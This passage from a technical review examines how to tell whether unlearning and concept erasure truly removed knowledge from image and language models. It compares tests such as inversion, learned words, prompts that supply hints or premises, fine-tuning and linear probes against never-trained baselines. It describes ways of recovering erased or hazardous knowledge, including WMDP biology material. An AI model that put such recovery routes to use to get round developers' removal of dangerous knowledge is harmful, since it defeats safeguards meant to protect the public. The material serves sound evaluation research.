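Researchers met a similar problem with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) investigated which objects such a generator leaves out. They gave it real photographs and looked for the closest pictures it could make.

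Searching for the input numbers that reproduce a picture worked for small GANs with five layers but failed for one with fifteen. It failed even on pictures the GAN itself had generated, for which a perfect input certainly existed. A bad copy might therefore only mean that the search got stuck.

They solved this by searching somewhere else. Write the generator as $G = G_f \circ g$, where $g$ is the first few layers and $G_f$ the rest. Bau and colleagues searched for the activations between the two parts, $r$, which $G_f$ then turned into a picture. These can take many values that $g$ would never produce, so

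$$\text{range}(G) \subset \text{range}(G_f)$$

The search now recovered the GAN's own pictures almost perfectly, so if it failed on a photograph, $G_f$ probably couldn't generate that photograph, and then $G$ couldn't either. A success didn't show that $G$ could generate the photograph, because $G$ might be unable to produce the activations the search found. The researchers state this limit and recommend the narrower search over input numbers for showing what a GAN can do.

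A GAN trained on photographs of churches drew scenes as if large human figures and fences had never been there, although its training pictures contained them. A GAN trained on bedrooms, and never on dining rooms, turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet. Replacing an object with something closer to its training data is the kind of result one would hope to see from a model without the target.

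Unlike a GAN's intermediate activations, a diffusion seed is the generator's real input, so if a seed reproduces the example, the generator can output it. But if the sampler can output every latent, a successful reconstruction is no evidence of what the model has learned. Failures are then more informative than successes, as in the wide GAN search.

When STEREO was used to remove Van Gogh's style, for example, the failed copies kept the painting's layout but lost the brushwork and strong colours. *TINA* suggests that STEREO's adversarial training may have disturbed the generator's internal representation of the style. That is plausible, but the edit may also have made the network harder to invert. Bau and colleagues' check, which tests reconstruction on pictures the generator drew itself, would help distinguish the two. If the STEREO-edited generator's own pictures can be reconstructed intact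 and Van Gogh pictures can't, the edit has probably damaged the representation of the style.

### Giving the model less to work with

A tester can also reduce how much the example reveals until it no longer contains the answer. Lu and colleagues tried several ways to do this on seven erasure methods and thirteen concepts, with more than 100,000 images.

Their mask was a square of 225 × 225 pixels in a picture of 512 × 512, so 81% of the picture of the church was still available to the generator. A classifier found the target in 62% to 69% of the pictures that the edited models completed, compared with 78% for the unedited generator. If the classifier was given the whole picture, it may have recognised the part that the tester supplied. The CLIP score for the masked area alone is more useful. It fell from 29.5 for the unedited generator to 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO, so the edits did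 affect what the models painted into the gap.

A partly finished picture contains less information about the target than a finished one. After 5 of the original model's 50 steps, it is still mostly noise, with perhaps a rough layout. The table shows how often a classifier found the target when edited models finished such pictures. It also shows the results for ordinary requests and for textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for the target from 100 pictures. The last column is for objects that the edit should have left alone.

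| Edit | Ordinary request | Learned word | Finished from step 5 | Finished from step 10 | Unrelated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
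| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

RECE also edits cross-attention. Task Vector fine-tunes a copy of the generator on the target and then subtracts a multiple of the resulting change in weights. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on pictures of the target.

Unlike TINA's results, these rates vary widely between edits. All seven score below 5% on ordinary requests, but from step 5 they range from 1% to 43%. The half-finished picture evidently doesn't contain the target in a form that any competent generator would complete. The last three generators also draw unrelated objects less well, but the one edited by gradient ascent still draws 52% of those correctly, so general damage doesn't explain its rate of 1.1%.

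Randomness is an even lighter form of help. Some samplers, unlike the deterministic one, add fresh noise at every step. Lu and colleagues increased this noise to as much as 1.85 times the usual scale and kept the ordinary prompt. The target, a church, then appeared in 21.9% of images for UCE, 30.7% for ESD-x and 27.7% for ESD-u. Random noise contains no information about churches, so they must have come from the model.

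The rates are harder to interpret because the team made 24 images for each prompt, with different settings, and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the target. Choosing one image out of 24 supplies fewer than five bits of information, but it gives the model 24 chances to succeed. Samplers with the normal amount of randomness had already reached 13% to 21% on these three edits, and the extra tries might explain the rest of the rise. A fairer comparison would give ordinary sampling 24 tries as well.

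### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an edit might work. It can interfere with the way the prompt guides the picture, or it can make the model less likely to draw the concept even without a prompt. The team calls these guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. Bayes' rule separates the two. For a picture $x$ and a concept $c$,

$$\log p(x \mid c) = \log p(x) + \log p(c \mid x) - \log p(c)$$

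Here $p(x)$ is how likely the model is to draw the picture with no prompt, and $p(c \mid x)$ is how strongly it connects the picture with the word "church". Avoidance changes $p(c \mid x)$ and leaves $p(x)$ mostly unchanged, while destruction lowers $p(x)$ for every picture of a church. Either can reduce the detection rate on ordinary requests to zero.

Inversion with an empty prompt bypasses the connection, so it can't detect an edit that works purely by avoidance, and its success on UCE is expected. It is also a poor test of destruction, because a seed can exist even when $p(x)$ is small.

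Classifier guidance is a more direct test. Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate the probability $f(z_t,t)$ that a noisy latent contains the target. At each step, they moved the latent in the direction that raises this probability:

$$z_t \leftarrow z_t + s\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{z_t}\log f(z_t,t)$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the push and $\sigma_t$ is the noise level. The classifier in effect replaces the connection that avoidance removed. If the model still gives churches a reasonable $p(x)$, a gentle push should be enough to make it generate them again. The team reports that this method revealed traces of the target even in models that had resisted other tests.

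However, the classifier learned what the target looks like from labelled examples, and it passes some of that information to the generator. At a high enough strength, the classifier might supply parts of the church. Running it at the same strength on a generator that was never trained would show how much of the church it can supply. Reporting the lowest strength that works would also help.

Lu and colleagues conclude that most current methods rely on avoidance. Their table supports this for UCE and ESD-x, which recover quickly with little help, and places gradient ascent furthest from avoidance. The methods in between are harder to classify. STEREO resists learned words but produces the concept more often when generation starts from step 10, and Task Vector can still fill in masked pictures. The methods also differ in how the concept disappears. When the team gradually increased the strength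 of an edit, gradient ascent and Task Vector degraded the concept steadily, while ESD switched more abruptly to varied alternatives.

### Ask for a different church

The most useful question about any of these tests is whether the help lets the model produce new instances of the target or only the one the tester supplied. A seed computed from a photograph of a church can make the model reproduce that photograph even if the model contains no information about churches. The seed can't so easily produce a different church, from another angle and in another style, because the photograph doesn't contain one.

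Learned words come close to testing whether the image came from the model or from the example. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a learned word is a list of 768 numbers, and the tester uses the same word for every image, with a new random seed each time. A single word can't store 50 different churches, so the details have to come from the model and the random seed. By contrast, recovering 50 pictures by inversion takes a separate seed for each picture, or 819,200 numbers in total.

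*TINA+* compares its attack with a method of this kind, called CCE. On a generator from which STEREO had erased the tench, inversion reproduced the fish from 66% of the supplied pictures. CCE learned a word from 30 pictures, and only 2% of the images it then produced showed a tench. The team sees the gap as evidence that the visual knowledge survives and that CCE can't reach it through the text. But the same gap would appear if inversion copied pictures that the model could no longer generate on its own. When the tench was erased with ESD instead, the rates were much closer, at 64% for inversion and 40% for CCE.

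New instances aren't conclusive either. People use learned words to teach a generator about things that weren't in its training data, such as a particular toy. A learned word for "church" might likewise combine towers, pointed windows and crosses that the generator can already produce from other training examples. A learned word can also capture the wrong thing. When the team tried to bring back Van Gogh's style with CCE, they mostly got portraits of Van Gogh.

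So the question works best with a never-trained generator for comparison:

| Edited model, with help | Never-trained model, same help | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Only the supplied church | Only the supplied church | The test copies pictures, and the result says nothing about the edit |
| Only the supplied church | No church | The edited model keeps something relevant, but perhaps not enough to draw churches |
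| New churches | New churches | General knowledge and the help are enough |
| New churches | No new churches | The edited model still knows about churches |

A tester could get all these outcomes from one experiment by adding random noise to a picture of a church and letting each model finish it with an empty prompt. With little noise, every competent model will return the same church. With a lot of noise, almost nothing of the example is left, and the result is close to an ordinary image drawn without a prompt. In between, the rough shape of a building survives and the model has to fill in the details. The tester can repeat this with different noise, record how often a church appears and how much it resembles the original, and compare the curves for the edited, unedited and never-trained models. Feature similarity scores such as those in *TINA+* can flag near-copies, although people should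 look at a sample too.

By this standard, the case against UCE and ESD-x is strong even without comparison to a generator that was never trained on the concept. Models erased with these methods can draw new examples of the erased concepts from a single learned word, and sometimes with only extra noise. The case against STEREO is much weaker. Inversion reconstructs most of the supplied images of tench, but learned words rarely produce a new one, and a generator that had never seen a tench might give the same results.

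## Put the missing knowledge in the prompt

When an edited language model answers correctly after reading a hint or a document, the answer may have come from the weights or from the prompt, as with a reconstructed church. With text, the model can also work out an answer that is neither stored in its weights nor stated in the prompt.

### One date, three prompts

Suppose a model has learned about an invented town called Ostrel, which celebrates Founders' Day on 4 May and holds its Lantern Fair on 14 May. A developer removes the date of the fair, and the edited model stops giving it when people ask. A tester then tries three prompts.

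In one prompt, the tester gives the fair's date and asks whether a visitor who leaves on 12 May will see the fair. The model correctly answers no. This takes only reading the supplied date and a little common sense, so the correct answer is not evidence about what the weights contain.

Another prompt tests cued recall by just asking the model to think about Ostrel and its lanterns before answering. If the model now gives 14 May, the date was almost certainly still in the weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it and a blind guess is right once in 365 tries.

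The last prompt adds the rule that the fair always takes place ten days after Founders' Day. The model retrieves the date of Founders' Day, 4 May, from its weights, adds ten days and answers 14 May. This is rederivation, because the model worked out the fair's date from the rule and a date the developer never promised to remove.

| Prompt | What a correct answer shows about the edited model | Never-trained model, same prompt |
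|---|---|---|
| States the date | It can read | Also correct |
| Mentions Ostrel and its lanterns | The date is still in the weights | Right about once in 365 tries |
| Links the fair to Founders' Day | It knows Founders' Day and can add | Also correct, if it knows Founders' Day |

Real prompts often mix these. A hint that the fair is in May leaves 31 possible dates, which raises the chance that a model never trained on the date will guess it from 0.3% to 3.2%. The rule about Founders' Day could also act as a cue and bring back the stored date without any arithmetic. A tester can check by changing the rule to twelve days. If the model still answers 14 May, the old date is in the weights. If it answers 16 May, it used the rule, but the old date may still be in the weights.

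### Supplying the answer

Shumailov and colleagues argue that unlearning can't stop a capable model from using knowledge that somebody supplies. They call it "ununlearning" when a prompt reintroduces knowledge that the model has lost or never had. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat M$ the edited one and $\hat X$ the forbidden material, they claim that with a suitable prompt

$$\hat M(\text{prompt} + \hat X) \approx M(\hat X)$$

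The edited model responds as the original did once the right text is in its prompt. As in the tiger example, even after perfect unlearning, the model can follow a definition or a set of instructions it has never seen before.

They conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They expect filters to have limits too, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. A developer could instead train the model to treat a subject as off limits, but the developer would have to foresee the harmful uses, and a malicious user could learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

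The paper contains no experiments, and it explicitly leaves out unlearning for privacy, where the argument is weaker. If someone's address has been removed from a model, a user who types the address into the prompt learns nothing new. For safety, the level of concern depends largely on how much the user has to supply. O'Brien and colleagues, discussing search tools, note that a person who can look up harmful information can use it without the model. The concern is greater when the user supplies a definition or a technical paper and the model does the difficult part.

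### Models that never saw the material

The same team's filtered models come close to testing the argument directly. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions. They used the same architecture and training settings for all of them, and repeated a little of the filtered data to reach the same total. Differences between the models should therefore come from the filtering or from chance variation between training runs.

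The strongest filter, described earlier, used a blocklist of about 6,000 terms. A weaker filter worked the same way in the main training stage, but in a final stage on higher-quality text, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored many of them. This reduced the share of final-stage documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering added less than 1% to training computation.

Always picking the longest option gets 46% on the WMDP biology test, so ordinary multiple-choice scores would have exaggerated what the models knew. The team dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options together, and the tester checks which answer it gives the highest probability. The research group EleutherAI lists the scores on *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page where it published the unfiltered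 model. Chance is 25% on both biology tests, and MMLU is the general academic exam.

| Model | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Unfiltered, then circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% |

The strongly filtered model scores at chance when the options are hidden. It scores 35% when it can see them, even though the filter removed most of the relevant papers. It may be using general biology to rule out wrong answers, or patterns in the options that the team's screening missed. A tester who saw an edited model score 35% on this test, without a filtered model for comparison, might conclude that the edit had left much of the knowledge in place.

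The last row shows how much the format matters. With the strongly filtered model as the never-trained comparison, excess recovery for circuit breaking is

$$\frac{29.5 - 35.4}{43.0 - 35.4} \approx -0.8 \;\text{ (options shown)}, \qquad \frac{29.1 - 24.4}{36.3 - 24.4} \approx 0.4 \;\text{ (options hidden)}$$

Both ratios are rough because the gaps between the original and filtered models are small. But by one test the edited model does worse than a lack of knowledge would explain, and by the other it has kept some of the knowledge.

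To test how well the models could use supplied information, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a layperson would find hard without it but trivial with it. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap may arise because the best answers combine the supplied text with prior knowledge.

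This supports Shumailov and colleagues in the easiest case, where the prompt contains the answer. It doesn't show what happens when the model has to infer something from the abstract that isn't stated there. These models would be poor subjects for that experiment because they are small and weren't trained to follow instructions.

Filtering also held up much better against further training than circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens from the kind of papers the filter had removed. The filtered models improved but stayed below the unfiltered one. The model with only circuit breaking soon returned to its old level, and training on unrelated Wikipedia text also quickly undid its protection. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of adversarial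 training. The team calls its result "resistance" rather than "robustness" because it expects that enough good data would eventually teach a filtered model the material. None of the defences worked when the testers trained the model on the papers and then also supplied the abstract.

Because only the training data differ, the filtered models are good but imperfect stand-ins for a model never trained on the subject. Filtering by a list of terms misses documents that discuss the subject in other words. It also removes harmless biology, which may lower scores for reasons unrelated to the target.

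The result for knowledge may not hold for behaviour either. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found that examples in the prompt could still bring out harmful answers. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which don't depend on precise knowledge.

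### Edits that damage reading

The ability to use supplied text can be an advantage. A company could run a filtered model on its own servers and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for users it trusts. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) consider more ordinary cases, such as a copyrighted chapter or a personal record that a developer must remove from the weights but a user may legitimately paste into the prompt. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, they found that unlearning often leaves the model unable to use the pasted text.

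They taught two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, about the invented authors in TOFU and then used six methods to unlearn 5% of the material. They then asked about the removed material with the correct answer in the prompt. On Gemma, scores fell by between 15.5% and 100% from their level before unlearning. On Qwen, five of the six methods lowered scores by between 13.4% and 100%.

RMU, which scrambles activations, scored below 0.05 out of 1 on both models. In one example, the prompt explained how an author recalled his birthplace, Kuwait, in his French writings, and the edited Gemma repeated the syllable "den". UNDIAL did the least damage. It trains the model towards new answers, whereas the other methods penalise the old ones. But it was less effective than RMU at suppressing the knowledge when the prompt contained no answer.

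A model that was never trained on the material should do well on this test, because it only has to restate a sentence from the prompt. An edited model that fails is doing worse than that, so a low score isn't evidence of thorough removal and may even suggest that the removal was incomplete. RMU gave the best balance in these experiments between forgetting the target and keeping other abilities, so its edited models probably break down specifically on the removed authors. To do that, they must still react differently to those authors than to others.

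Peng and colleagues repair the damage by adding a third term to the usual training objective:

$$\text{loss}(w) = -a\,F(w) + b\,K(w) + c\,D(w)$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ to make the loss small. $F$ is the error on the material to forget, and training increases it because it has a minus sign in the loss. $K$ is the error on the material to keep. The new term $D$ measures how much the edited model's answers differ from the original's when the prompt contains the removed fact. The numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ set the balance between the three terms.

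Across three methods, the average score with the answer in the prompt rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen. With RMU it rose to 0.99 and 0.97. Scores without the answer changed by only about two or three points on average. A developer can therefore suppress a model's recall without stopping it from using an answer in the prompt, at least when that answer is clear. For a dangerous subject, the developer may prefer that the model lose both abilities, as with circuit breaking.

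### Hints that contain no answer

Earlier studies, including one by Lynch and colleagues in 2024, recovered removed knowledge by training the edited model further. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out that this in effect produces a new model. They asked whether cued recall, which changes the prompt but not the weights, could also recover the knowledge.

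They began by measuring how much an answer depends on each word in the question. The contribution of word $x_i$ to answer $y$ is the drop in the answer's average log-probability, $LP$, when the tester leaves that word out of question $x$:

$$C(x_i, y) = LP(x, y) - LP(x \setminus \{x_i\},\, y)$$

Edited models often stopped relying on the words that had mattered before the edit. On questions about news articles, they relied on roughly the same words as before in 69.6% of the cases they still answered correctly, compared with 35.4% of those they now got wrong. The team then added a short instruction that drew the model's attention back to the important words. They tried different combinations of those words and always took the model's most probable answer.

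The table shows how many of the apparently forgotten questions the edited models then answered correctly, averaged over six unlearning methods. For comparison, it includes the rate when the team left the question unchanged and sampled several answers.

| Material | Several sampled answers | Attention drawn to important words |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 33.8% | 51.2% |
| Harry Potter books | 15.3% | 30.7% |
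| WMDP biology questions | 31.3% | 54.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that much of the knowledge was never erased. The emphasised words come from the question, so they contain no new fact, and for news and books a lucky guess is fairly unlikely. The evidence from WMDP is weaker because its questions are multiple-choice. With four options, $k$ independent guesses include the right one with probability

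$$1 - 0.75^k$$

which is already 58% for three guesses. Each combination of words gives the model another attempt, although these attempts aren't independent. A tester who tries combinations until one works is also using the answer key to choose the prompt.

The results for RMU fit this explanation. Its recovery rate was 9.5% on news and 14.3% on books, where the model had to produce its own answer, but 63.4% on the multiple-choice questions. The subjects also differ, so the format may not fully explain the gap.

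The paper's main results don't include the obvious control, which is to give the same hints and the same number of attempts to a model that never learned the material. This would be easy for the news articles, because they date from after August 2023 and Llama-2, one of the three models in the study, came out in July 2023. A copy of Llama-2 that hadn't trained on the articles could only guess or reason from the question.

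Suppose the edited model answers 54% of the questions correctly with the hints. The original model scores 100% because the team used only questions it had answered correctly. If a never-trained model gets 10% right with the same hints, excess recovery is (54 − 10)/(100 − 10), or about 0.49, and the hints have clearly brought out stored knowledge. If the never-trained model gets 45% right, excess recovery falls to 0.16.

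O'Brien and colleagues found that scores can rise without any recall. They trained filtered models on biology texts that another model had rewritten to be false, hoping to make the models know even less. Scores on the biology test often went up instead. False texts shouldn't teach correct answers, so the team suspects that they made the models more attuned to biology in general, and so better at exploiting patterns in the questions. A hint in a prompt might raise scores in the same way.

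### Facts that follow from other facts

An edit that removes a fact often leaves the premises from which a model could work it out. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give a formal definition of removal that takes this into account. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the facts that a model knows, $\mathcal{R}$ a set of rules for deriving facts from one another, and $U$ the facts that an edit removes. The deductive closure $\Omega(\mathcal{K} \setminus U, \mathcal{R})$ contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them. The edit "deeply" unlearns a fact $k$ if

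$$k \notin \Omega(\mathcal{K} \setminus U,\, \mathcal{R})$$

One of the invented facts is that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. Under a rule that ignores stepchildren, this fact follows from two others, that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and that he is Wyatt's father. An edit that removes this fact must also remove at least one of those two premises, or a model could still derive it from them.

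The team invented 100 people with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts such as birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules. They taught these to four language models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, then used four unlearning methods to remove 55 different family facts, one at a time. The best method easily removed the target fact alone, but also removing enough premises to stop the model from deducing it could mean deleting more than ten other facts.

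They call a set of facts minimal if deleting it blocks every route to the target but deleting any smaller part of it doesn't. There can be several such sets, so they score an edit against the set $U^*$ that it covers best:

$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model retains. No method reached 0.8 on both measures. Gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B did best, keeping an average of 77% of the other facts when recall was at least 0.8. Removing one fact therefore also removed roughly 160 of the model's 700 facts.

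Only a recall of exactly 1 meets the definition, because an edit that misses part of every minimal set leaves at least one route to the target open. A recall of 0.8 may make the deduction harder to find, but someone who knows a remaining route can still derive the target.

Real facts seldom follow from strict rules. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. They used several methods to remove 200 real facts from each of two models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They then tested which related facts the edited models still accepted, and had a stronger model, o4-mini, rate from 0 to 5 how well the removed fact could be inferred from them. In most settings, unlearning appeared at least 20% less effective by this measure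 than in a test of the removed fact alone.

Some of the inferences are loose. In one case, the judge inferred that an architecture firm had created a building in Toronto because the edited model had accepted that the firm was known for a certain property company and that the company owned the building. The guess is reasonable, but a property company can own buildings by many architects. Wei and colleagues checked 50 cases and found that the judge had used only the listed facts, not its own knowledge. But a model that had never learned who created the building might accept the same related facts and so support the same guess. Without testing such a model, we can't tell how much of what remains is a failure of the edit.

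### What it costs to remove the premises

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) try to block every route to a fact while removing as few premises as possible. In their Harry Potter example, a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can infer it from their father, Arthur, or from their mother, Molly. Blocking both routes requires removing at least two of the four parent-child facts. If the developer removes both facts about Ginny, for instance, the model no longer knows who her parents are.

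Their method searches the model's own knowledge for routes to the target. It then chooses the set of facts $C$ that cuts every route it has found at the lowest total cost:

$$C^* = \arg\min_{C \text{ cuts every route}} \; \sum_{t \in C} u(t)$$

Here $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$, so the method tends to sacrifice low-confidence facts. Confidence is a crude measure of how much losing a fact matters, because people may badly need a low-confidence fact.

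The team removed 100 facts about Harry Potter from each of two recent models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. The table shows results for one of the five unlearning methods, a version of negative preference optimisation that also trains on material to keep. A route score of 1, the maximum, means that the edit broke every known route to the removed facts. The other columns show how many answers to questions about nearby facts stayed the same.

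| What the edit removed | Route score, Qwen | Nearby answers unchanged, Qwen | Route score, Gemma | Nearby answers unchanged, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 100 facts | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| The facts and all their known premises | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| The facts and the chosen premises | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

Removing only carefully chosen premises does less damage than removing all of them. Using plain gradient ascent to remove every known premise from Gemma gave a perfect route score, but only because the model could hardly do anything afterwards. It also scored zero on nearby facts and on a reasoning exam.

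However, a fact may still be derivable despite a high average score, because one open route is enough. Each removed fact had about 32 verified routes in Qwen. If a score of 0.88 meant that the edit had broken 88% of the routes, about four would still be open for each fact. This is only a rough guide, because the score also gives partial credit for lowering the model's confidence. The method also does worse when more facts are removed. Across the five unlearning methods on Qwen, the average route score was 0.99 for 50 facts, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues think the search may have missed more of the routes to the additional facts.

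### Who does the reasoning

None of these three studies requires the edited model to make the deduction itself. Wu and colleagues apply their rules with a program, Wei and colleagues use a separate judge, and Wang and colleagues check whether the facts along each route are intact. The studies therefore measure what a skilled questioner could piece together from the model's answers. This is the right measure if the concern is a patient adversary, but it may overstate what a weak model reveals to someone who asks for the conclusion directly, since a model can store two premises without combining them.

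Better reasoning should narrow that difference. A model that works through a problem at length is more likely to find the connection without a hint, so an edit that seems to work on a weak reasoner could fail on a stronger one with the same knowledge. Testers should let the edited model reason for as long as it could in normal use. They shouldn't rely only on the steps it writes down, because these may not reflect how it reached the answer. Changing a premise, as with the rule about the Lantern Fair, tests that more directly.

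A developer can delete a stored fact and leave its premises in place, but the model may still be able to derive it. For example, if the stored date of the Lantern Fair is deleted, the model can still calculate it as long as it retains the date of Founders' Day and the rule linking the two dates, and can add ten. To prevent this, the developer has to remove one of these or stop the model from combining them.

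Losing the rule would matter little in Ostrel. In chemistry or biology, the premises may be ordinary textbook facts, and the ability to combine them is the same general reasoning that people use the model for. A model trained without the fact would still have both, so if a developer promises only to match such a model, the fact may remain derivable. A promise that nobody can derive it requires more than leaving the fact out of the training data.

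## Read the internal activations with probes

An edited model can get every question about a target wrong while its activations still contain the answers. Testers look for these answers with linear probes, which bypass refusals and scrambled outputs by reading the activations directly. But testers have to train a probe on labelled examples of the target, and some of its success may come from those examples, just as some of a model's success may come from a picture or hint it was given.

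### How to train and score a probe

Suppose a tester has recorded an edited image model's activations $h$ at one layer for 2,000 labelled pictures, half of which show churches. The probe estimates the probability that a picture shows a church as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts only $b$ and the weights $w$, one per activation, to make $p$ fit the labels as closely as possible. The tester then scores the probe on new pictures. To tell ten classes apart, the probe needs a separate list of weights for each class and picks the class with the highest total.

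A probe's high accuracy on its training pictures is weak evidence that the activations encode the property. If a layer has $d$ activations, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels, even random ones, on up to $d+1$ examples. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 512 activations before its final layer, so a probe on them could label 500 training pictures without error even if the property it was trained to detect didn't exist.

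New examples solve this problem only if they are new in the right way. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read grammar from a language model, such as whether a word is a noun. The same words occur in the training and test sentences, so a probe can do well by memorising a word list. Hewitt and Liang therefore gave each word a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. No model can have learned these labels in advance, so any success on this control task comes from the probe. They define

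$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Probes built from small neural networks had low selectivity because they did well on both tasks. Linear probes were more selective.

A control task detects a probe that memorises, but not one that identifies churches by reading something general, such as pointed windows, from the activations. To detect that, the tester has to train the same probe on the activations of a never-trained model. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2022) adds that even a good score shows only that the activations correlate with a property, not that the model uses it.

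### What perfect linear erasure covers

A developer can also make sure that linear probes fail. LEACE, a method that Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023), changes a layer's activations so that no linear probe can learn a chosen concept from them. Let $y$ be 1 for a church and 0 for anything else. The team proved that linear probes become useless exactly when both groups have the same average activations:

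$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid y=1] = \mathbb{E}[h \mid y=0], \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \text{Cov}(h,y)=0$$

"Useless" means that a linear probe trained with any of the usual (convex) loss functions can't reach a lower loss than a probe that ignores the activations and always gives the same answer. LEACE meets this condition with the smallest possible average squared change:

$$h' = h - W^{+}PW\,(h-\mathbb{E}[h])$$

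The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $P$ picks out the directions that still correlate with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, this removes one direction. The guarantee is exact for the data the developer used to compute the averages and approximate for new data.

LEACE can leave information that some probes can still read. Suppose a layer has one activation, which is −1 for half of the churches, 1 for the other half and 0 for every other building. Churches and other buildings both average 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove, and a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing. But a probe that squares the activation classifies every picture correctly. Even calling everything above 0.5 a church gets 75% right when the two groups are the same size, which is possible because LEACE's guarantee is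 about loss, not accuracy.

The network's next layer can do what the squaring probe does. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero between layers, and two such operations are enough to compute

$$|h| = \max(0,h) + \max(0,-h)$$

which is 1 for every church and 0 for everything else. A linear probe on that layer would then be perfect. Erasing a concept at one layer therefore guarantees nothing about later ones, and Belrose and colleagues also describe a procedure that applies LEACE at every layer in turn.

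### A class the model never saw

Gao and colleagues included a comparison with a never-trained model, which most probing studies lack. They trained each probe on pictures from all the classes, including the forgotten one, and scored it on separate test pictures. On CIFAR-10, they repeated the experiment with each of the ten classes as the target and averaged the results.

After SalUn removed a class, the edited classifier named it correctly 0% of the time. A probe on the same model's activations identified 92.6% of the class's pictures, compared with 94.0% for the original model. The probe also reached 77.4% on a never-trained classifier, so the small drop from 94.0% does not by itself show that SalUn changed almost nothing inside the model.

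NegGrad+, which reverses training on the forgotten class while training normally on the rest, also scored 0% at the output. Its probe score was 67.1%. Using the excess recovery ratio from earlier,

$$\text{SalUn: } \frac{92.57-77.35}{94.02-77.35} \approx 0.91, \qquad \text{NegGrad+: } \frac{67.09-77.35}{94.02-77.35} \approx -0.62$$

So 67% isn't a sign of leftover knowledge here, since the never-trained classifier does better.

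The classifier that was never trained on horses scores so well because its features for legs and fur, learned from deer and dogs, also suit horses. The probe gets 5,000 labelled pictures of horses and only has to learn how to combine these features. Gao and colleagues point out that people usually see this transferability as a main advantage of deep networks. It also means that a model's ability to separate horses from other things doesn't prove it was trained on horses.

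The results depend heavily on how much the developer removes. The table shows probe accuracy on the forgotten classes for three datasets. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes. The edited models' outputs were correct on the forgotten classes at most 3.4% of the time.

| Classes forgotten | Original | Never-trained | SalUn | NegGrad+ | Excess recovery, SalUn | Excess recovery, NegGrad+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
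| 1 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 94.0% | 77.4% | 92.6% | 67.1% | 0.91 | −0.62 |
| 3 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 94.0% | 67.3% | 89.6% | 73.9% | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| 1 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 75.0% | 85.2% | 77.8% | 67.2% | No usable value | No usable value |
| 10 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 75.9% | 60.9% | 72.7% | 62.3% | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 1 of 200 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 60.8% | 46.4% | 55.6% | 58.0% | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 20 of 200 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 66.1% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 54.7% | 0.73 | 0.68 |

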